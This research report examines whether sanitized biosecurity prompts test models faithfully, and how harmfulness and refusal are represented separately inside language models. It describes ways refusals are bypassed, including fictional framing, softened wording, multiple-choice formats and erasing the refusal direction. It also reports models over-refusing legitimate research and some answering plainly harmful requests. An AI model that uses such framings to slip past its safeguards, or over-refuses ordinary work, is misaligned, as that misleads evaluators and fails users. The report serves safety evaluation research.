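# Comparing internal harmfulness representations on sanitized and genuinely dangerous prompts

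## What sanitized prompts stand in for, and what can be read inside a model

Companies that build large language models, and the institutes that check their work, test whether a model will help someone cause serious harm by giving it harmful requests. For the most dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons, evaluators often use a sanitized prompt, which keeps the harmful aim but removes, blurs or replaces the dangerous specifics. The result is useful only if the model treats the sanitized prompt as it would treat the real one. Researchers can partly check this by comparing the numbers the model computes while it processes each version.

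Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would help a user make a particular human pathogen spread more easily. This request is a real hazardous prompt, because a full answer would give real help towards serious harm. She does not want to write the request in the detail an attacker would use, or to store the answer. So she invents an organism and asks how to make that spread instead. Her version is a fictionalized prompt, a sanitized prompt that moves a request to an invented substance, place or story. The model declines, and she would like to conclude that it would have declined the real request too. She is using her test as a behavioural proxy, meaning a test on safe prompts whose result stands in for behaviour on prompts she cannot run.

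A model may treat a sanitized prompt differently from the real request it stands in for. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reproduces the reasoning of a distilled model (one trained to imitate another) about an invented virus in a fictional world. The model reasoned that modifying real viruses was not allowed, but that a fictional story was acceptable if nobody meant harm. This single trace doesn't show how often models reason this way, but an evaluator who saw that model comply would have learned very little about how it would respond to the real request.

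Developers make similar swaps in real evaluations. For a test in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta and outside experts picked 15 low-risk organisms whose properties resemble those of high-risk agents. Specialists wrote 60 detailed protocols for obtaining and producing them, which yielded 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta's Code World Model got 43.6% right, and the best of three comparison models got 51.0%. The swap is reasonable for testing knowledge, because much of the laboratory skill carries over to high-risk agents. Willingness is harder to test this way, because using a safe organism removes the danger that a refusal should respond to.

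*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, includes sample wording for admitting such a gap. One example is a statement that a benchmark leaves out pathogens that people have used as weapons, "but we think it is still informative." That may be true, but it is difficult to check.

### Why evaluators do not simply ask

The most obvious reason to use sanitized prompts is that correct answers to real ones can be dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that measuring performance on a task like developing a biological weapon raises ethical and security concerns. They recommend safe proxy tasks but warn that proxies do not always predict performance on the real task. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) write in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that a direct measurement would require realistic high-risk questions paired with correct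 answers from experts. They knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a significant security risk. Their substitute has 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks, and they released the questions but withheld the answers.

Sometimes the question is hazardous too. Someone who wants help with a failed experiment has to describe the experiment, and a well-informed question can reveal which approach is worth trying. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, blacks out the parts of its published prompts that contain information about biological threats.

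Specialists do run such prompts in private. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts write 542 biology prompts, 398 of which a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for the most permissive model to 96.4% for the strictest. The team shares the prompts only on request. It also withholds the name of the theme on which the strictest models failed most often, which is understandable because most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) published two of their 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the testing company Gray Swan used 50 scenarios, each about a named agent or method and one concrete step in an attacker's work.

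So the barrier is lower than "cannot be run" suggests, at least for a vetted team with secure storage. But most evaluators are not on such a team, and the team cannot share its prompts with everyone who might want to check the result. *BioTIER* also leaves the present question open. It recorded whether models answered, but did not pair each hazardous prompt with a sanitized version or examine the models' internals.

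The law can prohibit a test altogether. In the United Kingdom it is a crime to create or possess child sexual abuse material, and the ban had no exception for testing. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers therefore could not test directly whether a model would produce such material, and that most relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, now lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes the aim as testing "without offences being committed in the course of the testing".

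The section protects a tester only once the regulations are in place and the tester has then received an authorisation. Section 112 lists the offences that such a defence could cover. Most concern images, but one is possessing guidance on abusing children, so a text-only model can raise the same problem. These provisions do not cover pathogens, where the restraint described above comes from the evaluators' own judgement about what to write, keep and publish.

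### The two claims behind a sanitized test

When the evaluator reasons from her invented organism to the real pathogen, she assumes that the model represents both versions as similarly harmful and that it would therefore behave similarly on both.

Either claim can fail without the other. A model might represent the two requests as equally harmful and still answer the fictional one, because training made it more permissive with fiction. It might also refuse both for unrelated reasons, the real request because of the danger and the invented one because the wording is odd. In that case the behaviour matches but the first claim is false. The reasoning about the invented virus fits more than one explanation. Perhaps the model represented the fictional request as less harmful, or it represented the harm in full and applied a rule that lets fiction through. The written reasoning does not settle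 which, but examining the model's internal representations might.

Looking inside the model directly tests only the first claim. To reach the second, the evaluator must also assume that how harmful the model represents a request to be determines how it responds. That is far from obvious, since a model may represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

### How a prompt becomes numbers

A language model does not operate on words as such. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's message begins and ends. The model turns every token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, the list is 4,096 numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vector it received:

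*new vector = old vector + the layer's correction*

The running total is called the residual stream. To compute a token's correction, a layer can use only that token and the tokens before it. A vector near the start of a prompt can therefore carry information only about the opening words, while vectors at the last few tokens can carry information about the whole request, including which organism it involves, what the user wants to do with it, and to whom. Researchers call the vectors at each token and layer the model's activations.

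After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An evaluator can instead pass a prompt through the layers once and save the activations without generating an answer.

The method is attractive for requests nobody wants answered because it does not require the model to produce a hazardous answer. Somebody must still write the hazardous prompt and feed it in, however, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders normally have only when a developer publishes the weights. A group that already holds restricted prompts could in principle run each one alongside a sanitized version and publish only figures for how similar the activations are. No published study appears to have done this with weapons-grade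 requests, so most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from milder ones.

When a model answers straight away, an evaluator can often let it write just enough words to reveal a refusal, then cut it off. But many current models reason at length before they answer, and the reasoning can contain the material the evaluator hoped to avoid. Marshall and colleagues allowed for this in their scoring by grading the reasoning as the output when a model returned an empty answer but its reasoning was recoverable.

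### Probes and refusal training

Thousands of numbers per token mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum,

*s = w · h + b*

where *h* is the activation vector, *w* a list of weights of the same length and *b* a constant. To build a probe for harmfulness, researchers collect prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless and record the activations at a chosen token and layer. They then adjust *w* and *b* until *s* comes out high for the harmful prompts and low for the rest. The real check is on prompts that played no part in the fitting. If the probe still sorts those correctly, the activations carry information that separates the two groups.

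When researchers write that a model "represents" a request as harmful, this is roughly the evidence they have. The evidence does not show that the model disapproves of anything or that it uses the information when it answers. The information may also reflect phrasing that the harmful examples happened to share, rather than harm itself.

The behaviour in the second claim comes largely from refusal training. A developer trains the model further on harmful requests, either showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing, until it declines similar requests by itself. Wintermute and colleagues call refusal training the main way developers reduce biosecurity risk. They also stress that a refusal can come from a separate filter, which the model's provider runs to screen prompts and outputs. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on legitimate research tasks, the filter caused refusals on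 40% of tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%.

Activations can help explain why a model refuses or answers a prompt, but they contain no information about a filter that blocks the prompt before it reaches the model. Suppose the evaluator sends both her prompts to a public service, and the service refuses the question about the real pathogen and answers the one about the invented pathogen. The model may have treated the two differently, or a filter may have blocked the real pathogen's name and let through the invented one because nobody had listed it. Filters can also change quickly. Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro again after some weeks and found that correct refusals had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while refusals at the filter level had gone from 0% to almost 100%.

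### Sanitized prompts and harmless twins

A "sanitized" prompt can be one that keeps the harmful aim but omits dangerous details, or one that removes the harm altogether, and confusing the two would invalidate the comparison. The evaluator's prompt about an invented organism is the first kind, since the imagined user still wants people to fall ill but the prompt lacks the specifics that would make an answer useful. She could instead have kept the sentence structure and removed the harm, by asking how to make baker's yeast spread more evenly through dough. A prompt like that, which has the wording or structure of a harmful request without the harm, is a harmless twin.

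Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built twins of this sort into *RefusalBench*, a test of 19 models. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set keeps the framing of the task constant while the biological risk rises from benign through borderline to dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends), so the benign prompt is the harmless twin of the other two.

If the evaluator's first claim is right, a harmfulness probe should score her sanitized prompt about an invented organism close to the real pathogen question, and the harmless yeast question well below both. If the yeast question scores as high as the pathogen question, the probe is probably picking up the form of the sentence, and a high score on the sanitized prompt would not support her claim. If the sanitized prompt scores as low as the yeast question, replacing the specifics also removed whatever the model was responding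 to.

By this definition, a question about growing one of Meta's 15 low-risk organisms is a harmless twin, although the organisms look like sanitized versions of dangerous ones. The question keeps the form of the protocol but removes the harm. It can still test a model's knowledge, but it would not work as a test of willingness to help with harmful requests, because a well-behaved model should answer it.

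## How sanitized prompts are made and what each method changes

An evaluator can make a dangerous request safer to use by leaving out operational detail, inventing an agent, substituting a less hazardous relative, softening the wording, or moving the hazard into an attached file. Done well, all five methods keep the harmful aim, but each changes something else about the prompt that could also shift the model's activations. Five properties are worth tracking: the aim (what the user wants to achieve), the topic, the wording, the specificity (how much detail is given), and the realism (whether the things mentioned exist).

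A request about petty theft is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose the real request is "My neighbour is away until Sunday. How do I open the brass padlock on his shed so I can take his bicycle?"

### Leaving out operational detail

The simplest edit is to shorten the request to "How do I steal a bicycle from a locked shed?" This keeps the aim and topic and adds no invented details, but it removes the padlock and the deadline and halves the length.

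Evaluators cut details from dangerous prompts because a vague question usually gets a vague answer. For the same reason, a model could reasonably treat the shorter prompt as less dangerous. A harmfulness probe that tracks what the user wants should score the two prompts alike, while one that tracks how much damage a full answer could do should score the shorter prompt lower, and that gap would be accurate. Evaluators need to decide which result they expect before they measure.

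Models also differ in how much they respond to detail. For the BioTIER benchmark, Marshall and colleagues had language models rate each prompt on its detail, its creativity, the skill it implied and its practicality, which ranged from directly usable requests to general concepts. They then analyzed the refusals of 52 models to find the main patterns. The largest, which accounted for 61% of the variation, was how often a model refused overall. The second accounted for 10% and followed practicality. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Cutting the detail from a prompt might therefore change one developer's refusals much more than another's.

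An evaluator can also remove so much that the request is no longer harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses "sanitized query" for a request with its harmful content removed and only the harmless context left, and the method includes a check that GPT-4o will answer it. In this report, that is a harmless twin, so anyone borrowing "sanitized" prompts from another study should check which kind they are.

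### Replacing the agent

A fictionalized version of the theft might read: "On the island of Vell, people tie their sheds shut with a tide-knot. How do I undo my neighbour's so I can take his bicycle?" The aim and most of the sentence structure stay the same. The prompt looks as specific as before, but the detail no longer refers to anything real. The model might also respond to the fiction or recognise that the prompt is a test.

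The invented name also lacks the model's other associations with the real one, and danger may be only one of them. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, asked small models about substances that are illegal in the United States but not biologically toxic, such as how to grow psilocybin mushrooms. Some models refused these questions more often than questions about hazardous biology, which suggests that refusal depends partly on legality and notoriety. DeLeeuw built the study over a hackathon weekend, so it is weak evidence. But if a famous name triggers refusals by itself, a model will refuse questions about an invented organism less often, even when it represents the harm correctly.

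A prompt can also be partly sanitized by keeping the real-world setting but leaving the agent unnamed. Some BioTIER prompts obscure the type of agent so that a model cannot rely on recognising a name.

The evaluator could instead choose a real but less hazardous request of the same kind, such as "How do I open the toy padlock on my sister's diary so I can read it?" The wording, specificity and realism barely change, which makes this the cleanest edit in principle. But the harm is much smaller, and the harmful aim can easily disappear. If the diary were the user's own, for example, the prompt would be a harmless twin of the original.

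Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure how much such a substitute differs from the real task. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking it requires, the fields of knowledge, the resources and the risks, and combine them into one similarity score. In their example, the real task is planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials, and the substitute is designing a protocol to make a benign protein of similar structure. The score is 0.78, from which they predict an 88% chance that the substitute is valid. All of the numbers are illustrative, but they show how a substitute can be similar overall and still differ most in risk, which is what a refusal should respond to. The four risk numbers differ by 0.4 to 0.6 between the two tasks, while the other 14 differ by at most 0.2.

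Models do not always refuse less often when experts judge the danger to be lower. BioTIER has 249 prompts about catastrophic biological harm and 149 about legitimate research that someone could exploit. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the Beam model refused 62.9% of the first group and 67.3% of the second. The gap is small and the two groups cover different topics, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a milder agent always makes a model more willing to answer.

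### Changing only the target

To isolate the effect of a swap, researchers need to hold the rest of the prompt constant. Weidener and Brkić tried this in RefusalBench, which uses matched triples of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts. In their published sample triple, each prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a staphylococcal toxin in the dual-use version. The US government regulates this toxin as a select agent because of its potential for misuse.

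Each of the 19 models received every prompt five times. Strict refusal, which doesn't count partial answers with caveats, averaged 20.0% on benign prompts, 33.6% on borderline ones and 41.8% on dual-use ones. Refusal varied far more with the model than with the target. On the same prompts, overall strict refusal ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

A model that refuses or answers nearly every prompt would be of little use for checking a sanitized prompt. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign prompts and 95.3% of the dual-use ones, so it would probably refuse both prompts in a pair regardless of their content. Llama would answer both. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the benign prompts and 81.7% of the dual-use ones, so matching responses from it would be more informative.

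The task also affected refusal rates when the target was harmless. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of benign human proteins and 83.6% of requests to design enzymes from them. An evaluator who swaps the organism and also adjusts the task, perhaps because the old task makes no sense for the new organism, will not know which change affected the result.

Even these triples are less closely matched than they appear. Weidener and Brkić report that prompt lengths did not differ significantly between the risk tiers, and that no technical keyword for one tier was exclusive to it. But in their published sample, the dual-use prompt calls its target a "toxin" and a "select agent", names different design software from the benign prompt, and demands tighter binding. A probe could separate the two prompts by those two terms alone. In a strict minimal pair, only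 the words that decide a prompt's label would differ.

RefusalBench also has 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Weidener and Brkić built them from the same high-risk sources as the dual-use prompts, but gave each an explicitly harmful goal, asked for actionable output and removed any defensive or medical purpose. They expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 attempts.

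The controls also show that a stated aim can matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the dual-use prompts and 96.0% of the controls, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused 6.8% and 89.3%. GPT-5.4 Mini instead refused fewer of the controls (10.7%) than of the dual-use prompts (42.1%). The controls also used different templates and a different scoring method, so the aim was not the only difference. But for at least some models, sanitizing a prompt by blurring its purpose may remove most of what triggers a refusal, even if the dangerous organism stays in.

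### Softening the wording

The evaluator might keep every fact and change only the tone, as in "How can I borrow the bicycle from my neighbour's shed, which has a brass padlock, before he gets back on Sunday?" The aim, topic, specificity and realism stay the same, but the new wording states the aim less openly.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) reworded requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used safety datasets, to sound less alarming while keeping the same intent. It tested 10 models on the reworded requests and found that earlier conclusions about model safety no longer held. If that result generalizes, a model's refusals on a bluntly worded test would not reliably predict how it responds to the same requests in ordinary language.

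Softening does not make a prompt safe to run, because a full answer would be just as useful to an attacker. Under the definition used here, a softened version of a real hazardous prompt still counts as one. Softening matters to evaluators mainly because it happens by accident. Someone who replaces a pathogen with an invented organism will often remove the threatening verbs too, so the two prompts differ in two ways but only one is recorded.

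### Hiding the hazard in attached data

A request can also be bland because the alarming part is in an attached file. "What do I need to open the lock in this photo?" looks innocent until the reader sees that the photo shows the neighbour's shed. The wording changes and the specifics move from the text to the file, but the aim, topic and realism can all stay the same.

Wintermute and colleagues built BioSecBench-Refusal around this gap between text and data. Its 46 Red-Team tasks are fictional scenarios that resemble research but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. One published example asks for help producing a protein, and only the sequence in the file shows that the protein is toxic. The other 61 tasks, called Routine, come from published research and often contain alarming words although the work is legitimate. The published Routine example asks for molecules that would bind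 to a snake toxin, the kind of work that leads to antivenom.

The team ran every task three times on 16 configurations, each pairing a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the Routine tasks, which were legitimate work, more often than the Red-Team tasks. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

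Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface text triggers refusals on both the routine and the Red-Team tasks. Routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen", and even the Red-Team tasks, which avoid obvious warning words, contain technical language that a filter might recognise. The correlation between the two refusal rates supports this less than it seems to, because a developer that was strict about all biology would also have high rates on both sets. The stronger evidence is that models refused the concealed hazards less often than the routine tasks, when they should have refused them more often if refusals depended on the underlying danger. But the two sets are not matched item by item, and a model that missed the hazard in a file may have lacked the skill to find it.

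In most configurations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did, and the model's activations cannot explain the filter's refusals. The same problem affects RefusalBench, where 99.8% of the strict refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and Brkić read this as a property of Anthropic's whole service, including any filtering, not as a measurement of the model's weights.

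Researchers can avoid provider filters by running a model with published weights on their own machines, but these models tend to refuse less. Of the open-weight models that Marshall and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest correct refusal rate, at 47.1%. So the models that outsiders can examine internally are mostly not the ones that refuse most strictly.

Hazards hidden in a file also make activations harder to compare, because an agent's activations cannot contain information about the file's contents before it opens the file. A low score at the end of the user's message would show only that the message seemed harmless. The researcher would have to measure again after the contents enter the model's input, and even then the model might not work out what the sequence does.

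| Edit | What stays fixed | What moves | Danger of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out operational detail | Aim, topic, realism | Specificity, length, some wording | Lower, unless the model supplies the missing detail |
| Inventing an agent | Aim, most wording, apparent specificity | Topic, realism | Low, unless the method also works on a real agent |
| Using a less hazardous relative | Most wording, specificity, realism; aim only with care | Agent, size of the harm | Lower, though some skills carry over |
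| Softening the wording | Aim, topic, specificity, realism | Wording, how openly the prompt states its aim | Unchanged |
| Hiding the hazard in attached data | Aim, topic, realism | Wording, where the specifics appear | Unchanged, unless the data are harmless too |

### Answer format

Prompts about the same subject can require different kinds of answers. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this difference with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They made an open-ended version of each question by removing the answer options and, where necessary, rephrasing it. The two models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open-ended version most of the time.

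The difference also appeared in Llama's activations. The team compared them with the refusal direction, the direction in activation space whose strength determines whether a model declines or complies. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Questions that Llama usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form and 0.035 to 0.038 in multiple-choice form. Harmless control questions scored about 0.03, so by this measure a hazardous question with four options looked almost like a harmless one. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B. The study also measured only refusal, so its results don't show whether the model still represented the question as harmful.

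This makes it harder to interpret refusal rates from multiple-choice tests with substitute organisms. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a refusal rate of only 3–4% for gpt-oss on Meta's two biological proxy tests. The model may have answered because the organisms were low-risk or because the format gave it little opportunity to refuse.

### What a pair has to record

Before comparing activations, researchers need a record of everything that differs between the two prompts, starting with the edit and both full texts. If the real prompt has to stay secret, they can replace its text in the published record with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact text. Weidener and Brkić published hashes of their control prompts so that anyone who later obtains a prompt through approved channels can confirm it is the one they tested.

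Experts should then rate both prompts for aim, topic, specificity and realism, and rate the danger of a full answer separately from the aim. BioTIER's records are a good starting point. For each prompt, Marshall and colleagues list the risk group, theme, type of agent, any named agent and the user's apparent skill, along with their ratings for detail and practicality. The record should also include length, because BioTIER's benign prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, and a probe could tell the two groups apart by length alone.

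The record should also include the answer format and everything the software adds around the user's words. DeLeeuw found that Google's Gemma 4 E2B refused 65 of 75 prompts with the usual marker tokens and none without them. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, can affect refusals as much. When Weidener and Brkić tried four alternative system prompts on five models, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

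For each result, researchers should note the exact model version, the date, and whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on hosted models change "from one day to the next". A saved copy of an open-weight model avoids that problem, but researchers still have to record the layer and token where they read the activations.

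Each pair needs its own controls on the same model, a harmless counterpart that the model should answer and a plainly harmful request that it should refuse. Three of the models in RefusalBench almost always answered the harmful control. The activations of such a model may still be worth comparing, but if it answers both prompts in a pair, that would not show that it treats them alike.

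## Separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal

After recording a pair of prompts, an evaluator has to choose whether to measure, inside the model, how harmful it represents each prompt to be or how strongly each prompt pushes it towards refusing. Recent experiments suggest that these are separate quantities, though researchers have often treated them as one.

### The refusal direction

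A single vector can switch refusal on or off in many models, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each model they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

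*r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts*

They did this at every layer and at every template token (the marker tokens that software adds after the user's words). The refusal direction is the version of *r* that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

When the team erased *r* from a model's activations, the model refused far fewer of 100 harmful test requests. When they added *r*, it refused harmless ones. With *r* added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

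That answer could mean that *r* represents harm, or adding *r* may only have pushed the model into the opening words of a refusal, after which it produced the reason that usually follows. Researchers have used similarity to the refusal direction to predict whether a prompt is harmful. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect and warned that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They also noted that two earlier research groups had claimed that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

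Their prompts did not separate harmfulness from refusal, because the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and answered nearly all of the harmless ones. Subtracting the internal representations of harmless prompts from those of harmful prompts was therefore almost the same as subtracting answered from refused. Epifantsev and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their study of answer formats by subtracting answered from refused directly.

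Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 11 refusal directions in Gemma 2 9B. As the researchers added each direction more strongly, refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts followed similarly shaped curves, but the model's stated reasons for refusing could differ. In one example, the model declined by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, a reason unrelated to harm.

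### Prompts on which harm and refusal come apart

To separate the two signals, researchers need prompts that the model handles wrongly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) sorted plainly worded instructions into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. They used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

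The team used the instructions that the model handled correctly, refused harmful ones and accepted harmless ones, as reference groups and checked where the mistakes fell. An accepted harmful instruction should lie near the refused harmful ones if activations group by harm, and near the accepted harmless ones if they group by refusal.

The result depended on which token the team examined. They compared the end of instruction (t_inst), the last token of the user's request, with the end of prompt (t_post-inst), the last template token before the model answers. Activations at either token can reflect the whole request. The team chose these two because the models refused far fewer harmful instructions without the template tokens, much as DeLeeuw found with Gemma 4 E2B. Refusal therefore seemed to form at least partly between the two positions.

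At each position and layer, the team computed the average activation of each reference group. They then scored every other prompt by how much closer it lay to one average than to the other:

*belief score = average over layers of [cos(h, m_harmful) − cos(h, m_harmless)]*

Here *h* is the prompt's activation, *m_harmful* is the average activation for refused harmful instructions, *m_harmless* is the average for accepted harmless ones, and *cos* is cosine similarity. If a request about stealing a bicycle has a similarity of 0.62 to the harmful average and 0.55 to the harmless one in one layer, that layer contributes 0.07. A positive average over all layers puts the request on the harmful side. The team calls the score at the end of the instruction the model's belief about harmfulness and the score at the end of the prompt its belief about refusal, though "belief" here means only which average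 the activations are closer to.

At the end of instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful group, and harmless instructions that it refused lay closer to the harmless group. At the end of prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model refused. The team also checked neighbouring tokens, but only at the end of instruction were both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

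The grouping does not yet prove that there are two signals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the possibility that activations at the end of the prompt also group by harmfulness, but as the model has misjudged it. The model would then accept a harmful instruction because it represented that instruction as harmless.

The labels for accepted and refused instructions are another weakness of the end-of-instruction analysis. Zhao's team assigned them by running the model without the template tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated that step on 18 models and found that it mostly made the answers incoherent. In Llama 3 8B, removing the tokens raised the number of harmful instructions counted as accepted from 39 to 226, while the share with which the model had really complied fell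 from 88% to 10%. The original analysis therefore probably counted some instructions as accepted when the model had not really complied with them.

Even so, the difference between the positions persisted when Mishra and colleagues kept the template in place and tested 15 models from four developers. Among harmful prompts that other models refused equally often, they checked whether the belief score could pick out the ones that the model being tested refused. The score typically ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 59% of the time at the end of instruction and 76% of the time at the end of prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

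A second test used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt should get 0 on this test, because it cannot explain why two models responded differently. The typical result was 0.04 at the end of instruction and 0.23 at the end of prompt. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word opens a refusal got about 0.45. So the end of prompt carries much more information about the model's own refusal than the end of instruction, which carries only a little.

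One harmless request in the study asks for four synonyms for "happy" that the user can "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, and only the end-of-instruction score flagged it as harmful, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma 3 12B refused it, and only the end-of-prompt score flagged it. The end-of-instruction score did not track refusal in either model, but in Llama it misclassified a harmless request.

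### The reply inversion task

Stronger evidence comes from changing a model's activations and seeing how its output changes. Zhao's team built a harmfulness direction by taking activations at the end of each instruction and subtracting the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. A prompt's harm score is the projection of its activations onto that direction.

Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. This suggests that the two signals are separate but doesn't prove it. Wollschläger et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that two directions at right angles can still fail to be independent when researchers intervene on them.

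Steering (adding a direction to the activations while the model runs) also failed at first to separate harmfulness from refusal, because adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. The team needed a task in which the models would respond differently depending on whether the added direction represented harmfulness or refusal.

Their solution, the reply inversion task, turns each instruction into a question about itself:

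1. The researchers place an instruction, such as making a cake, after the words "User wants to".
2. They add a question: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'."
3. They run the model normally. It answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb.
4. They run it again while steering along one of the directions and check whether the answer changes.

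The task reverses the usual link between harm and refusal words, so the harmful request should get "Certainly" and the harmless one "No". The results for the team's two examples are below.

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

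Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer as if baking a cake could cause harm. The same direction makes a model refuse an ordinary harmless request, so it produces whichever answer would fit a harmful request in that context, rather than simply favouring positive or negative words.

Adding the refusal direction left the answer about the cake request at "No" and changed the answer about the bomb request from "Certainly" to "No". The change on the bomb request makes it unlikely that the cake answer stayed the same just because the direction had no effect. The direction seems to make negative words more likely whatever the question is. This also weakens the counterargument about misjudged harm, since a direction that carried the model's judgment of harm, right or wrong, should have pushed both answers towards "Certainly".

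A reader asked the authors whether answering "No" counts as refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question at all. They replied that the "refusal rate" they plot for this task is the share of "No" answers, and that they had limited the model to two answers so that the two directions could produce opposite results. They also said that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the vector does, and that the effect may be shallow, making refusal words more likely without representing a decision to decline. When the reader asked what would happen if the prompt did not specify the two answers, the authors said the model might sometimes decline and sometimes still answer something like "No".

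These replies narrow the claim about refusal, but the main result does not depend on the word "refusal". Steering along the two directions had opposite effects on answers to the same question, which would be hard to explain if both directions represented the same thing.

The team also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A harmfulness direction built from requests about fraud and theft might therefore measure harmfulness poorly in requests about pathogens. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) studies such differences with an adapted version of the reply inversion task. The researchers add the part of the harm signal specific to one category and count how often a model's answer about a harmless instruction changes to "Certainly".

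### Latent Guard

If a model represents a request as harmful but fails to refuse it, that signal could help catch the failure. Zhao's team built a filter called Latent Guard on this idea. It computes the belief score at the end of the instruction and flags the prompt if the score is zero or higher. Computing the reference averages takes only about 100 harmful instructions that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered.

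Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content. They found that Latent Guard, used with Qwen2, correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that use persuasive arguments to get past refusal training, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard 3 or better across the different kinds of test.

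In another experiment, adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further to accept harmful instructions, reversed the models' refusals but left the internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. The same prompt could therefore get similar harm scores in the original and fine-tuned models, even though the original refuses it and the fine-tuned model answers. An evaluator who measured only harmfulness would miss this difference in behavior.

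The 75% figure is less impressive than it looks because every prompt in the persuasion test was harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mishra's team ran a harder test with 2,248 reworded requests, in which many harmful requests sounded more acceptable and some harmless ones sounded alarming. They measured AUROC, the chance that a filter scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both filters were almost perfect on ordinary prompts. On the reworded ones, Latent Guard fell to a median of 0.62, while Llama Guard 3 scored 0.81 and beat Latent Guard in every model.

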